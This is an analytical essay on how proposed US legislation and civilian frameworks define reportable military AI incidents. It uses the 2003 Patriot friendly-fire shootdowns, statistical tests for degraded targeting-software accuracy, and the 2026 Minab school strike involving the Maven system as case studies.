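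The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. On a natural reading, this covers both the cancelled shot at the survey drone and the recogniser's flaw while the gun is still in the depot, because a flaw is a circumstance. The House bill would instead class a near miss as an incident and a dormant fault as a vulnerability.

Grouping near misses with flaws found in testing loses some information. A crew that stopped a shot with one second to spare has learned that training and procedures did not prevent the situation, which an engineer who found the flaw on a test bench has not learned. A database that marks both as hazards would need another field to tell them apart. But the reporter does not have to decide how close the call was, only whether the hazard could "plausibly" lead to harm. That test is easier to meet than the "slightly different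 circumstances" in the US military's definition of a near miss.

In February 2025 the OECD followed with a common incident reporting framework of 29 items, seven of them mandatory. The items include what happened, who was harmed, how severe the harm was and what the system was doing. The framework does not require anyone to report, but it lets two countries with different legal triggers describe the same event in the same terms, which is useful when a company has sold the same faulty model to both.

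### The definitions side by side

| | EU serious incident | California critical safety incident | OECD incident and hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm threshold** | Death, serious harm, irreversible disruption or breach of rights | Any bodily injury, or a catastrophe; none for deception | Any listed harm for an incident; plausible harm for a hazard |
| **Causation** | Direct or indirect | Injury or harm must result from the event | Direct or indirect |
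| **Near misses** | Not covered | Not covered, apart from some deception | Hazards |
| **Loss of control** | Only if it leads to a listed harm | Named, but only with death or injury | Not named; a hazard if harm is plausible |

If a driverless vehicle ignored a stop command for ten seconds on an empty training ground, neither the EU nor the California law would require a report. The event would probably be an OECD hazard, which nobody has to report. The June text of the House bill, which has separate criteria for disengage commands and control, goes well beyond all three on this point. Congress has reason to word the bill carefully, because no civilian regulator has yet shown how to apply a mandatory duty to report a loss of control that hurt no one.

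### What armed forces cannot borrow

The OECD's list of harms does not work for weapons, since it would count every hostile drone a gun destroys as an incident. The EU text works slightly better because the draft guidance describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, which excludes destroying the intended target. But that description would also exclude cases where a weapon performs exactly as designed and kills people because the design was bad. No civilian text includes a test based on what the commander intended or the rules permitted.

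Civilian definitions also don't cover failed missions. The closest category is disruption of an essential service, such as a water supply, which applies more readily to a failure at a power station than to a failed patrol. If the surveillance drone misses nine vehicles and the battalion turns back, the EU would treat that as a malfunction and would not require a report.

Including such failures as indirect causes of harm could make the definition too broad. Suppose the drone overlooks a rocket launcher that kills four soldiers the next morning. Had the software found it, the artillery would have destroyed it, so the error meets the Commission's test for causation. By the same reasoning, every enemy success might be an incident for any sensor that could have prevented it. The US mishap rules avoid this by exempting enemy action. A separate criterion for degraded performance, as in the House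 bill, is the better solution because it lets a unit report the missed launcher without deciding what caused the soldiers' deaths.

The OECD's incident monitor relies largely on press coverage, which would miss most of what happens at a military headquarters because of secrecy. California already limits disclosure in its civilian system. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law and requires officials to "strongly consider" national security before passing them on. The public is to receive anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

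An armed force could publish at least summaries of its incidents, but these would not help border police who run the same recognition software as the army. If the software fails to detect people in long grass, the police need to know that, but not where the army discovered it. A military definition could require the office that receives incident reports to decide, for each confirmed fault, whether it can send civilian users a technical warning without operational details.

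### Attempts at a common definition

Most recent work on harmonisation has focused more on the form of reports than on the events that trigger them. When the European Commission released its draft guidance in September 2025, it said in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) that it sought alignment with the OECD's monitor and reporting framework. In the draft, it promises alignment "wherever possible", which leaves the EU's higher threshold in place.

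The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, published guidance on generative AI in July 2024 that uses nearly the OECD's definition of an incident. NIST's definition covers cases where a system directly or indirectly "contributes to" harm, while the OECD's uses "leads to" instead. This difference matters for decision-support software. NIST's wording fits the farmer's lorry well because it applies without anyone having to decide whether the software or the officer caused the harm. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST noted in it that there were no formal channels for reporting AI incidents.

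President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also tasked NIST with working with industry so that the standards and methods of incident response teams take account of AI. This task covers how teams respond once they are called in but doesn't define which events should be reported to them, so it would not remove the differences between the House bill, the Senate bill and the state laws.

Under SB 53, California may accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict and addresses catastrophic risk. A developer that follows the federal rule then need not report to the state. If Congress enacted supplier reporting along the lines of the Gillibrand bill, California could consider whether that law qualified. The state probably should not accept it as a complete substitute, because no report would go to a civilian safety office and the bill's exception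 for behaviour already disclosed to the Department of Defense could leave an injury in California unreported.

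## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. The Tornado shootdown is an especially useful test of the House bill because the Patriot's software and crew destroyed a friendly aircraft while following their approved rules.

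### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a truck-mounted cabin where two soldiers watch the screens. The computer compares each object's flight path with stored criteria and displays a symbol for what the object appears to be, such as a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions. The battery can also send the object a radio query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft should reply automatically. This equipment, called IFF ("identification friend or foe"), used an unencrypted code called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4.

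In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on Army air-defence systems. He explains that the battery needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where far fewer objects could be mistaken for a missile.

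The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights over Iraq in 30 days but nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. With some 60 batteries tracking those flights, even a very low rate of identification failures could kill someone.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. (Official documents often give the date as 22 March because they use Greenwich Mean Time.) The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry, which established this sequence:

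1. The second Tornado began its descent at about 18,000 feet, and its flight path matched the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile.
2. The screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards the battery.
3. The battery sent an IFF query and received no reply.
4. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The pilot and navigator died instantly. If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

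The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 successfully before the engines started. The Patriot's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

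The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report by a television journalist who had travelled with a Patriot unit, cites Army sources who said the radar showed a cruise missile. The board's account of what the crew saw is different, and seems more reliable because the board had statements from British and American witnesses.

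### The F-16

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot took the battery for an enemy missile site and fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt no Americans, according to the Central Command statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. (CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* dates the event to 25 March.)

It is unclear whether the Patriot had misclassified the jet. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* describes the lock as preparation for firing. If a wrong classification led to the lock, the software contributed to the damage, and the House harm criterion would probably apply. If the radar was only tracking a friendly aircraft, the software made no error, and the problem was that the pilot did not know whose radar it was.

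### The F/A-18

Just after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier from the Karbala area. According to Central Command's findings, described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported an incoming missile to a command centre, which accepted the report. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it, and each report made the others look more credible.

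Riggs's sources said the second battery's screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery itself. The soldiers could have called up data showing whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or the slower speed of an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked.

Probably no one meant to fire at that moment. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone would check again before firing, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. According to Hawley, the officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire by itself.

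The Washington Post reports instead that the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of a news story on NBC News Clone, quotes Central Command's summary as describing an order to "launch status" and a violation of the procedures for obtaining it. If the quotation is accurate, it fits Hawley's account better than the Post's.

The sources also disagree about what the radars detected. Central Command concluded that the operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley believes that radar interference created a false track with no missile behind it, and that the interceptor's seeker then found the F/A-18 nearby. Both accounts could be partly right. A radar measures distance by timing echoes, so if it picks up another radar's pulse reflected off an aircraft, it may show an object in the wrong place. The jet could then have helped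 create the false track without being where the screen showed a missile.

Investigators may never settle this. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, and the Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

The two shootdowns therefore had different causes. The Tornado was a real object that matched an overly broad description, and the crew who fired at it were poorly connected to other units. The connections between units spread the mistake that led to the F/A-18 shootdown, and an officer gave an order without realising what it would do. Better communications might have saved the Tornado, but not necessarily the F/A-18.

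### Whether the Patriot counts as AI

The Patriot system used in 2003 would very probably count as AI under the federal definition that the House bill uses, which does not require a system to learn. Its computer classified objects, predicted where missiles would land and, in automatic mode, decided when to fire. The public AI Incident Database lists both shootdowns, with press coverage such as The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004). Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* also uses the Patriot as an example. Neither source has legal authority, but they show that others also treat the system as AI.

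A Patriot crew may not think of their equipment as AI. The system entered service in 1984, and Hawley writes about it almost entirely in terms of "automation". The House draft would give the crew little help in deciding whether it counts as AI, though the department could publish a list of older systems that do. The Senate repository would cover the Patriot either way.

### Harm inside the guardrails

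Even if the Patriot is an AI system, the Tornado's loss does not fit the guardrail criterion, because the software applied its programmed criteria and the crew followed their rules of engagement. The guardrail criterion would add nothing to the harm criterion if a bad result were enough to prove a breach. That is the problem with arguing that every air-defence unit has an unwritten guardrail against shooting down friendly aircraft.

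A better argument is that the battery lacked Mode 1 codes. It would have been outside its approved limits if standing orders had forbidden it to operate without them, but the board reported no such ban.

The phrase "authorized parameters", which the House committee added in June, does not help either. The broad classification criteria were authorised parameters, and the software stayed within them when it classified the Tornado as a missile.

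The F/A-18 shootdown comes closer to qualifying because somebody apparently broke the launch procedures. But the criterion is whether the AI system operated outside its guardrails, and the Patriot worked as designed in automatic mode with its launchers ready. The standby order was a guardrail in the ordinary sense, and an officer lifted it by mistake.

The criterion for degraded mission performance might not apply to either shootdown. The Patriots' mission was to stop ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board judged their missile defence "a substantial success". A unit could argue that the mission went well even though three friendly airmen died.

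The harm criterion covers both events, provided that harm caused by a mistaken belief counts as "unintended". Like the officer who fired on the farmer's lorry, the crew who shot down the Tornado meant to hit their target but were wrong about what it was. If that made the harm intended, the definition would also exclude the loss of a Navy jet in December 2024, which the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile, as described in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The F/A-18 shootdown of 2003 is easier to classify as unintended, at least on Hawley's account, because the officer did not yet mean to fire at anything.

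A report should still record whether the system broke a limit. When a battery operates outside its approved settings, it may be the only one that needs fixing. But if it kills someone while operating within them, the settings are probably wrong and need to be corrected in every battery that uses them.

### What "causes" requires

The harm criterion applies only if the AI system "causes" the harm. The British board identified eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado. These six show how the responsibility was spread:

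| Factor | What the board concluded | Part of the AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| No Mode 4 reply from the Tornado | A reply would have prevented the shot | No |
| Broad classification criteria | They should have been much tighter | Yes |
| The crew's quick decision | Waiting would probably have led to a new classification | No |
| Missing Mode 1 codes | They made the accident more likely | Arguable |
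| Poor communications | A wider picture would probably have helped the crew | Arguable |
| The aircraft's route | Planners might have chosen another if they had considered the Patriots | No |

Central Command emphasised the first of these. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that officials attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's transponder. If "causes" meant only the most important cause, the Army could have relied on that finding and reported nothing, because the fault was in a British aircraft.

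Under a common legal test, a factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, so one harm can have several causes. The Tornado would have landed safely if its transponder had replied, or if the Patriot's criteria had excluded its flight path. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

The test needs a limit, since nobody would have fired without a radar either. A sensible limit is to count only cases where the system's wrong output made the difference. If the screen had shown an unidentified aircraft and the crew had fired anyway, the software would not have caused the deaths merely because it was running. In fact, the crew fired because the screen showed a missile flying at them.

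The crew made the final decision and could have waited, but their choice depended heavily on a symbol that the Army had taught them to trust. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the Army's head of air defence later worried about "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley goes further and argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. That seems too strong for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, whom the board considered fully trained, although their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. His argument is still a good reason not to assume that a human decision excuses the software.

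In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at the command centre because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought the recommendation relied on hindsight, and Central Command later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

An investigation can look beyond one person's mistake to how equipment, people and rules together failed to keep a system safe. Scott McCarthy analysed the Tornado's loss this way in a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, using a method called STAMP. A first report can't provide that kind of analysis, especially if the recorders are broken. Congress could make the reporting duty easier to apply by having it cover harm to which an AI system "may have contributed" and leaving the fuller analysis to investigators.

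### The false tracks before the shootdowns

The Patriot had shown signs of trouble long before March 2003. CBS News reports that crews using simulated missiles had problems with friendly fire in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002, and in one case would have shot down four F-16s. Before the invasion, a battery in Jordan saw false missile tracks. An internal Army report that Riggs cites found that nobody had passed this information to Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

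*"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), which also relies on Riggs's reporting, reports hundreds of false tracks before and during the invasion. Soldiers had only unreliable mobile phones to check them with other batteries.

The House bill would cover some of these events more clearly than others. In Kuwait, Riggs saw soldiers watching an apparent missile on their screens when an employee of Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. That near miss meets the criterion for potential harm. The exercise with the four F-16s also meets it, because it was meant to show what crews would do with real missiles.

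A false track that appears when no aircraft are nearby and disappears after a few seconds is harder to classify. Firing at it would waste an interceptor, which may not be "significant" harm. But if Hawley is right about the F/A-18, an interceptor that finds no missile may hit a real aircraft instead. Few crews could have foreseen that before 2 April, so the same false track might have become reportable only after that date. Hundreds of false tracks are easier to classify together, because they could show a material loss of reliability or a systemic issue that counts as a vulnerability.

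Reports of false ballistic missiles might have helped prevent the second shootdown, but probably not the first. The Tornado was a real aircraft that met the criteria for a different weapon. To prevent its loss, someone would have had to notice that those criteria were too broad and report them as a vulnerability.

More reports would not have guaranteed action either. Riggs saw a battalion officer writing daily reports about the false tracks, and the officer said the reports were going to higher command. The House programme would have added a central office that could compare reports from Jordan and Kuwait and warn every battery. But a department-wide response could have meant switching off the Patriots until fixes were in place, while commanders feared missiles with chemical warheads.

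Commanders restricted the Patriots after each shootdown. The standby order that followed the Tornado's loss failed within days. Hawley writes that after the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask for permission, but Iraq fired no more missiles that the Patriots had to stop, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction would have done.

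## Targeting software and the measurement of degraded performance

The Patriot's computer classified objects one at a time for two soldiers in a cabin. Newer targeting software helps a headquarters work through hundreds or thousands of possible targets, so a drop in the software's quality is harder to notice. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System. Officials familiar with a Pentagon inquiry say that staff relied too heavily on it before a strike hit an Iranian school in February 2026.

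### What Maven does

The Department of Defense launched Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video with machine learning, because analysts had more footage than they could watch. In February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. An official at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, later said Maven had helped identify the targets. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, describes this as the first such public statement about individual American strikes.

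The current system, from the software company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs rather than analyzing images alone, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) calls it a "data-fusion and decision-support program" that helps officers identify the most important targets and choose weapons for each. Data fusion means connecting information from different sources, such as a satellite image and a database entry about the same building.

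Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes how staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging within one program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. The program also draws on large language models such as Anthropic's Claude. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reports that The New Yorker counted four clicks between identifying a target and destroying it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when.

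Maven can go wrong in at least two ways. Its image software may mistake a lorry for a rocket launcher. Engineers can measure this kind of error by comparing the software's labels with the correct ones. Maven may also correctly detect a two-storey building but link it to a record that wrongly lists it as a barracks. A test of image recognition would miss this second error because the software identified the building correctly.

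### Baseline, measure and period

Someone has to choose a baseline, a measure, a period and a threshold before applying the House bill's criterion on materially degraded performance to targeting software, because the bill doesn't specify any of them.

Suppose officials approve an image detector after it labels 84% of test images correctly, but it later gets only 76% right in a field check. The approval test is the obvious baseline, and human performance is another. If human analysts would get 70% of the same field images right, the detector still helps the mission. If the test images were unusually easy, the detector may never have been capable of 84% in the field, and officials should correct the baseline as well as the software.

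A single accuracy figure can also hide which kinds of error a system makes. A detector that gets 76% of 400 images right makes 96 mistakes. In one unit, these might be 90 missed launchers and six civilian lorries labelled as launchers, and the mission may fail. In another, they might be six missed launchers and 90 mislabelled lorries, and the unit may kill civilians. A reporting rule should therefore set separate limits for missed targets and false detections.

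The measurement period matters because a short failure can have little effect on an average. If the detector is right 84% of the time for 28 days and 50% of the time during a two-day dust storm, its average for the month is still about 82%. A monthly check would show a drop of only about two points, even though a commander who ordered strikes during the storm was using a detector that was wrong half the time.

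To measure a detector's performance, staff also have to determine what the images actually show. If they check only the objects that the detector marks as targets, they can count its false alarms but not the targets it missed. To count both, they need to check a random sample of all the images, including ones in which the detector found nothing.

### Whether the drop is real

The unit's 76% comes from a sample, so chance may explain some of the drop. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the detector's true accuracy, calculated by a method whose ranges include the true figure about 95 times in 100. With 100 images, the usual formula is 0.76 ± 1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 ÷ 100), which gives about 68% to 84%. This range just reaches the approved figure, so the unit can't be sure that accuracy has dropped. If the unit finds 76% again with 400 images, the range narrows to about 72% to 80%, and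 the drop is very probably real.

With 100 images, whether the interval includes 84% depends on the formula. The Wilson interval, another standard method, runs from about 67% to 83% and narrowly excludes it. If reporting depends on such a calculation, the rule should name the formula, because otherwise two offices acting in good faith could reach different answers from the same images.

The approval score is also an estimate. If officials tested the detector on 200 images, an 8-percentage-point drop measured on 100 field images has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is too wide to show that performance fell. With 400 field images, the margin is about 7 points, so a drop of the same size is enough to show a decline.

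All of this assumes that each image adds new information. Four hundred video frames of one parked lorry don't, because a detector that gets the first frame wrong will probably get most of the others wrong. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If an office checks 200 unchanged detectors a month and reports every one whose whole interval lies below its true baseline, chance alone will produce about five reports.

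### Whether the drop is material

Even when a drop in accuracy is certain, it may not be material. A fall from 84% to 76% raises the error rate from 16% to 24%, which means 50% more errors. At 2,000 images a day, the headquarters gets 160 extra errors. Correcting them takes more than five hours of work a day if analysts check every label and spend two minutes on each error. If nobody has time to check, an error may lead to a strike on the wrong vehicle.

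Officials can set a limit for acceptable degradation before the detector goes into service, but statistics can't determine what that limit should be. They might require a report when the whole interval lies at least three points below the baseline. The result from the 400 images would meet that test because the top of its interval is almost four points below the 84% baseline. To meet a five-point test, the unit would need about 780 images with the same result.

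A fixed margin prevents a commander from calling a drop in performance immaterial after seeing it. It would be a poor rule by itself, because a detector can keep its average score while failing completely on one kind of building. A sensible rule would keep the margin and also require commanders to report any single error that came close to causing serious harm.

### Three causes of a lower score

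A detector's score may fall because its software or surroundings changed, or because an enemy interfered. Each cause has a different remedy, so a report is much more useful if it helps engineers tell the causes apart.

An update can improve a detector's recognition of ships but accidentally worsen its recognition of lorries, and the remedy may be to restore the old version. A detector's score can also fall when its surroundings change, even if the software does not. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would not do well on images of Russia or Germany. Weather can have a similar effect. Suppose a detector gets 88% right in clear weather and 68% in haze. If four-fifths of the images used to approve it were clear and the rest hazy, its overall score was 84%. In a region where three-fifths of the images are hazy, the same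 detector scores 76%. Restoring an old version would not help, but officials could restrict the detector to clear days or train it on more hazy images.

An enemy can use camouflage and decoys, or tamper with a model's training data. In Air Force Times, a speaker named Matviyuk estimated that automatic targeting captured less than half of the targets in the war in Ukraine because they were all camouflaged.

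Engineers can separate most of these causes by rerunning the detector. If the current version does worse than the approved version on the original test images, the model has changed. If the approved version also does badly on the field images, those images are harder. Comparing hazy images only with other hazy images removes the effect of the weather. Any remaining drop may be an enemy's work, especially if the errors cluster around sites the enemy most wants to hide. The categories overlap, since tampering with training data also changes the model.

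The House criterion is better read as covering all three causes. A narrower reading would cover only the first, on the grounds that when haze lowers the score, the weather has degraded the mission and the AI system has merely failed to compensate. But the criterion applies to realistic conditions, which normally include weather and enemies, so excluding their effects would defeat much of its purpose.

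### Maven's published accuracy

Bloomberg published Pentagon data on Maven in 2024. According to Air Force Times, the data showed that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

These figures predate the version of Maven that Central Command used in 2026 and are weak evidence about it, but they show how much a finding of degradation depends on the baseline. In ordinary use, Maven already scored 24 points lower than the analysts. Its score of 29% in a storm was far below its overall average but normal for its past performance in storms.

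They also measure only one part of the system. An analyst working with Maven may do better than either would alone, or may become careless and do worse, and testing only the software can't show which. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that many claims about how well this technology works remain untested, although military leaders credit Maven with greatly reducing the time needed to find and strike targets.

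### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Some other accounts put the death toll at 175.

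In March a preliminary military investigation found the United States responsible for the strike on the school, according to people familiar with the investigation who spoke to The New York Times (2026). US forces hit the school by mistake while attacking an adjacent base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied. Sources for Reuters (2026) and The Washington Post (2026) gave similar but more tentative accounts.

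The school stood on land that had once belonged to the base. By around 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the two, and satellite images from the next year showed a football field and brightly painted structures. The Free Press Journal, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reports that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019. The note went into a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility.

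The same account cites an earlier report that officers used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But an image from about 2019 should have shown the walls and the field, so the military's image may have been older or less detailed than reported.

By mid-October the Pentagon had not released its full report, and officials planned to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest. The House defence bill would require the department to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. The report may still be slow to come out, because the department decides when the investigation is complete. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been almost complete for several months, but a Pentagon spokesman said it was still going on.

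A separate fact-finding mission reported to the UN Human Rights Council that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime because it was an indiscriminate attack. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report isn't binding. The mission's conclusion is about whether the attack was legal and doesn't establish what the software did.

A long investigation does not have to delay an incident report. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. The department could have filed a first report within a day and left the cause blank.

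### What people know about the role of AI

Bloomberg's sources say Pentagon investigators found that overreliance on AI contributed to the strike. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to detect old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

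According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If that platform was part of Maven, or fed its warnings into Maven, the software did warn staff about the problem. If it was a separate program, staff could have overlooked its warnings while trusting Maven to warn them. Anyone classifying the incident would need to know which of these happened.

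The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. Claims that Claude helped choose the school are speculation. Central Command used Claude on the first day of the war, but that doesn't connect Claude to this target.

### Human choices or the software's speed

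One view is that people caused the strike and would have done so with any software. Somebody failed to correct the database, and nobody compared the old images with new ones. Defense One (2026) reported that the department had also cut its civilian-protection programme from just under 200 people to around two dozen before the war. Central Command said it needed at least nine of its 16 civilian-protection specialists and had one left.

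In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares the strike to two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 and one on misidentified people in 2021. Human Rights Watch similarly argues in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

The other view is that the software's speed helped turn an old mistake into a fatal one. The technology scholar Kevin Baker accepts that people failed to update the database but adds that others had built a system "fast enough to make that failure lethal". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a September hearing in Washington had the same worry. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that former officials told Newsweek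 the systems mostly did what their programmers intended but that people may be unable to keep up.

Speed can do harm even if it doesn't make anyone less careful. O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month. Suppose one target record in 2,000 is dangerously out of date (an invented rate), and careful reviewers catch nine in ten of these. A campaign against 1,000 targets would hit 0.05 such sites on average, and a campaign against 13,000 would hit 0.65, or 13 times as many. If hurried reviewers caught only half of the outdated records, the larger campaign would hit 3.25, five times as many as with careful review.

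For this school, the evidence for human error is stronger. The old record is well documented, but nobody has published how long reviewers spent on the target or whether another day would have helped them catch the mistake. Semafor notes that a reviewer who saw only old photographs had little reason to doubt that the site was military. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to get a new photograph or search the other system.

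The two views are compatible. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming first attack left less time to finalise targets. People gave that order, and software that prepares targets quickly makes such an order easier to carry out.

### Where the AI system ends

If harm from a mistaken belief about a target counts as unintended, the House harm criterion covers the strike as long as an AI system caused the harm. Whether an AI system caused it depends mostly on what counts as part of the system.

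The table compares three possible boundaries. As with the Patriot, a system counts as a cause if its wrong output made the difference.

| Account of the strike | Software only | Software and its data | Software, data and human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven accurately displayed an outdated record | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Staff wrongly expected Maven to detect old data | Probably not, unless officials had approved it for that task | Covered | Covered |
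| Officials ignored warnings from the software | Not covered, since the software worked | Covered, because the record was still wrong | Covered, and probably a breach of guardrails too |
| The pace left too little time for checks | Arguable | Covered | Covered |

If the data count as part of the system, a report is due under all four accounts, so the department would not have to settle the argument between Palantir, the Defense Intelligence Agency and Central Command first. If only the software counts, officials could delay a report for months while they investigate, and might then decide that none was due.

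Whether performance degraded also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Maven's software got worse before February. The database did get worse, because its entry for the site became wrong when the school opened. Human review also got worse if the specialists who left used to catch such errors. Even then, a commander could argue that one wrong target among more than 1,000 did not materially degrade the mission. That argument holds if performance is measured by the number of targets destroyed, but not if the mission includes protecting civilians.

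The federal definition of AI favours a narrow boundary for the system, because under its wording a database entry appears to be an input and a reviewer a user. The House bill's category for vulnerabilities is wider because it includes "related" components. An unconnected database with old target records would fit that category well, even before any strike. The June text mentions people and machines working together only in its statement of purpose, which doesn't change the definition of an incident.

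If the AI system is defined to include everyone who handles a target, almost every mistaken strike by a modern headquarters becomes an AI incident, including one in which an officer misreads a correct map. Congress could avoid this by counting an event as an AI incident only when an AI system passes on false information that affects a decision, or when people rely on the system for a check that it does not perform. The first test would cover the outdated record and the second would cover misplaced trust in Maven, but neither would cover the officer's misreading of the map.

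This rule would also stay the same when the software changes. After the strike, Palantir built tools to recheck the intelligence and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. If those tools fail to flag another school wrongly listed as a target, that will be a software failure under even the narrowest definition. In February, before the tools existed, the same mistake could be attributed to bad data from the customer. A definition that covers only software would therefore make a supplier answerable for more incidents each time it added a safety check.
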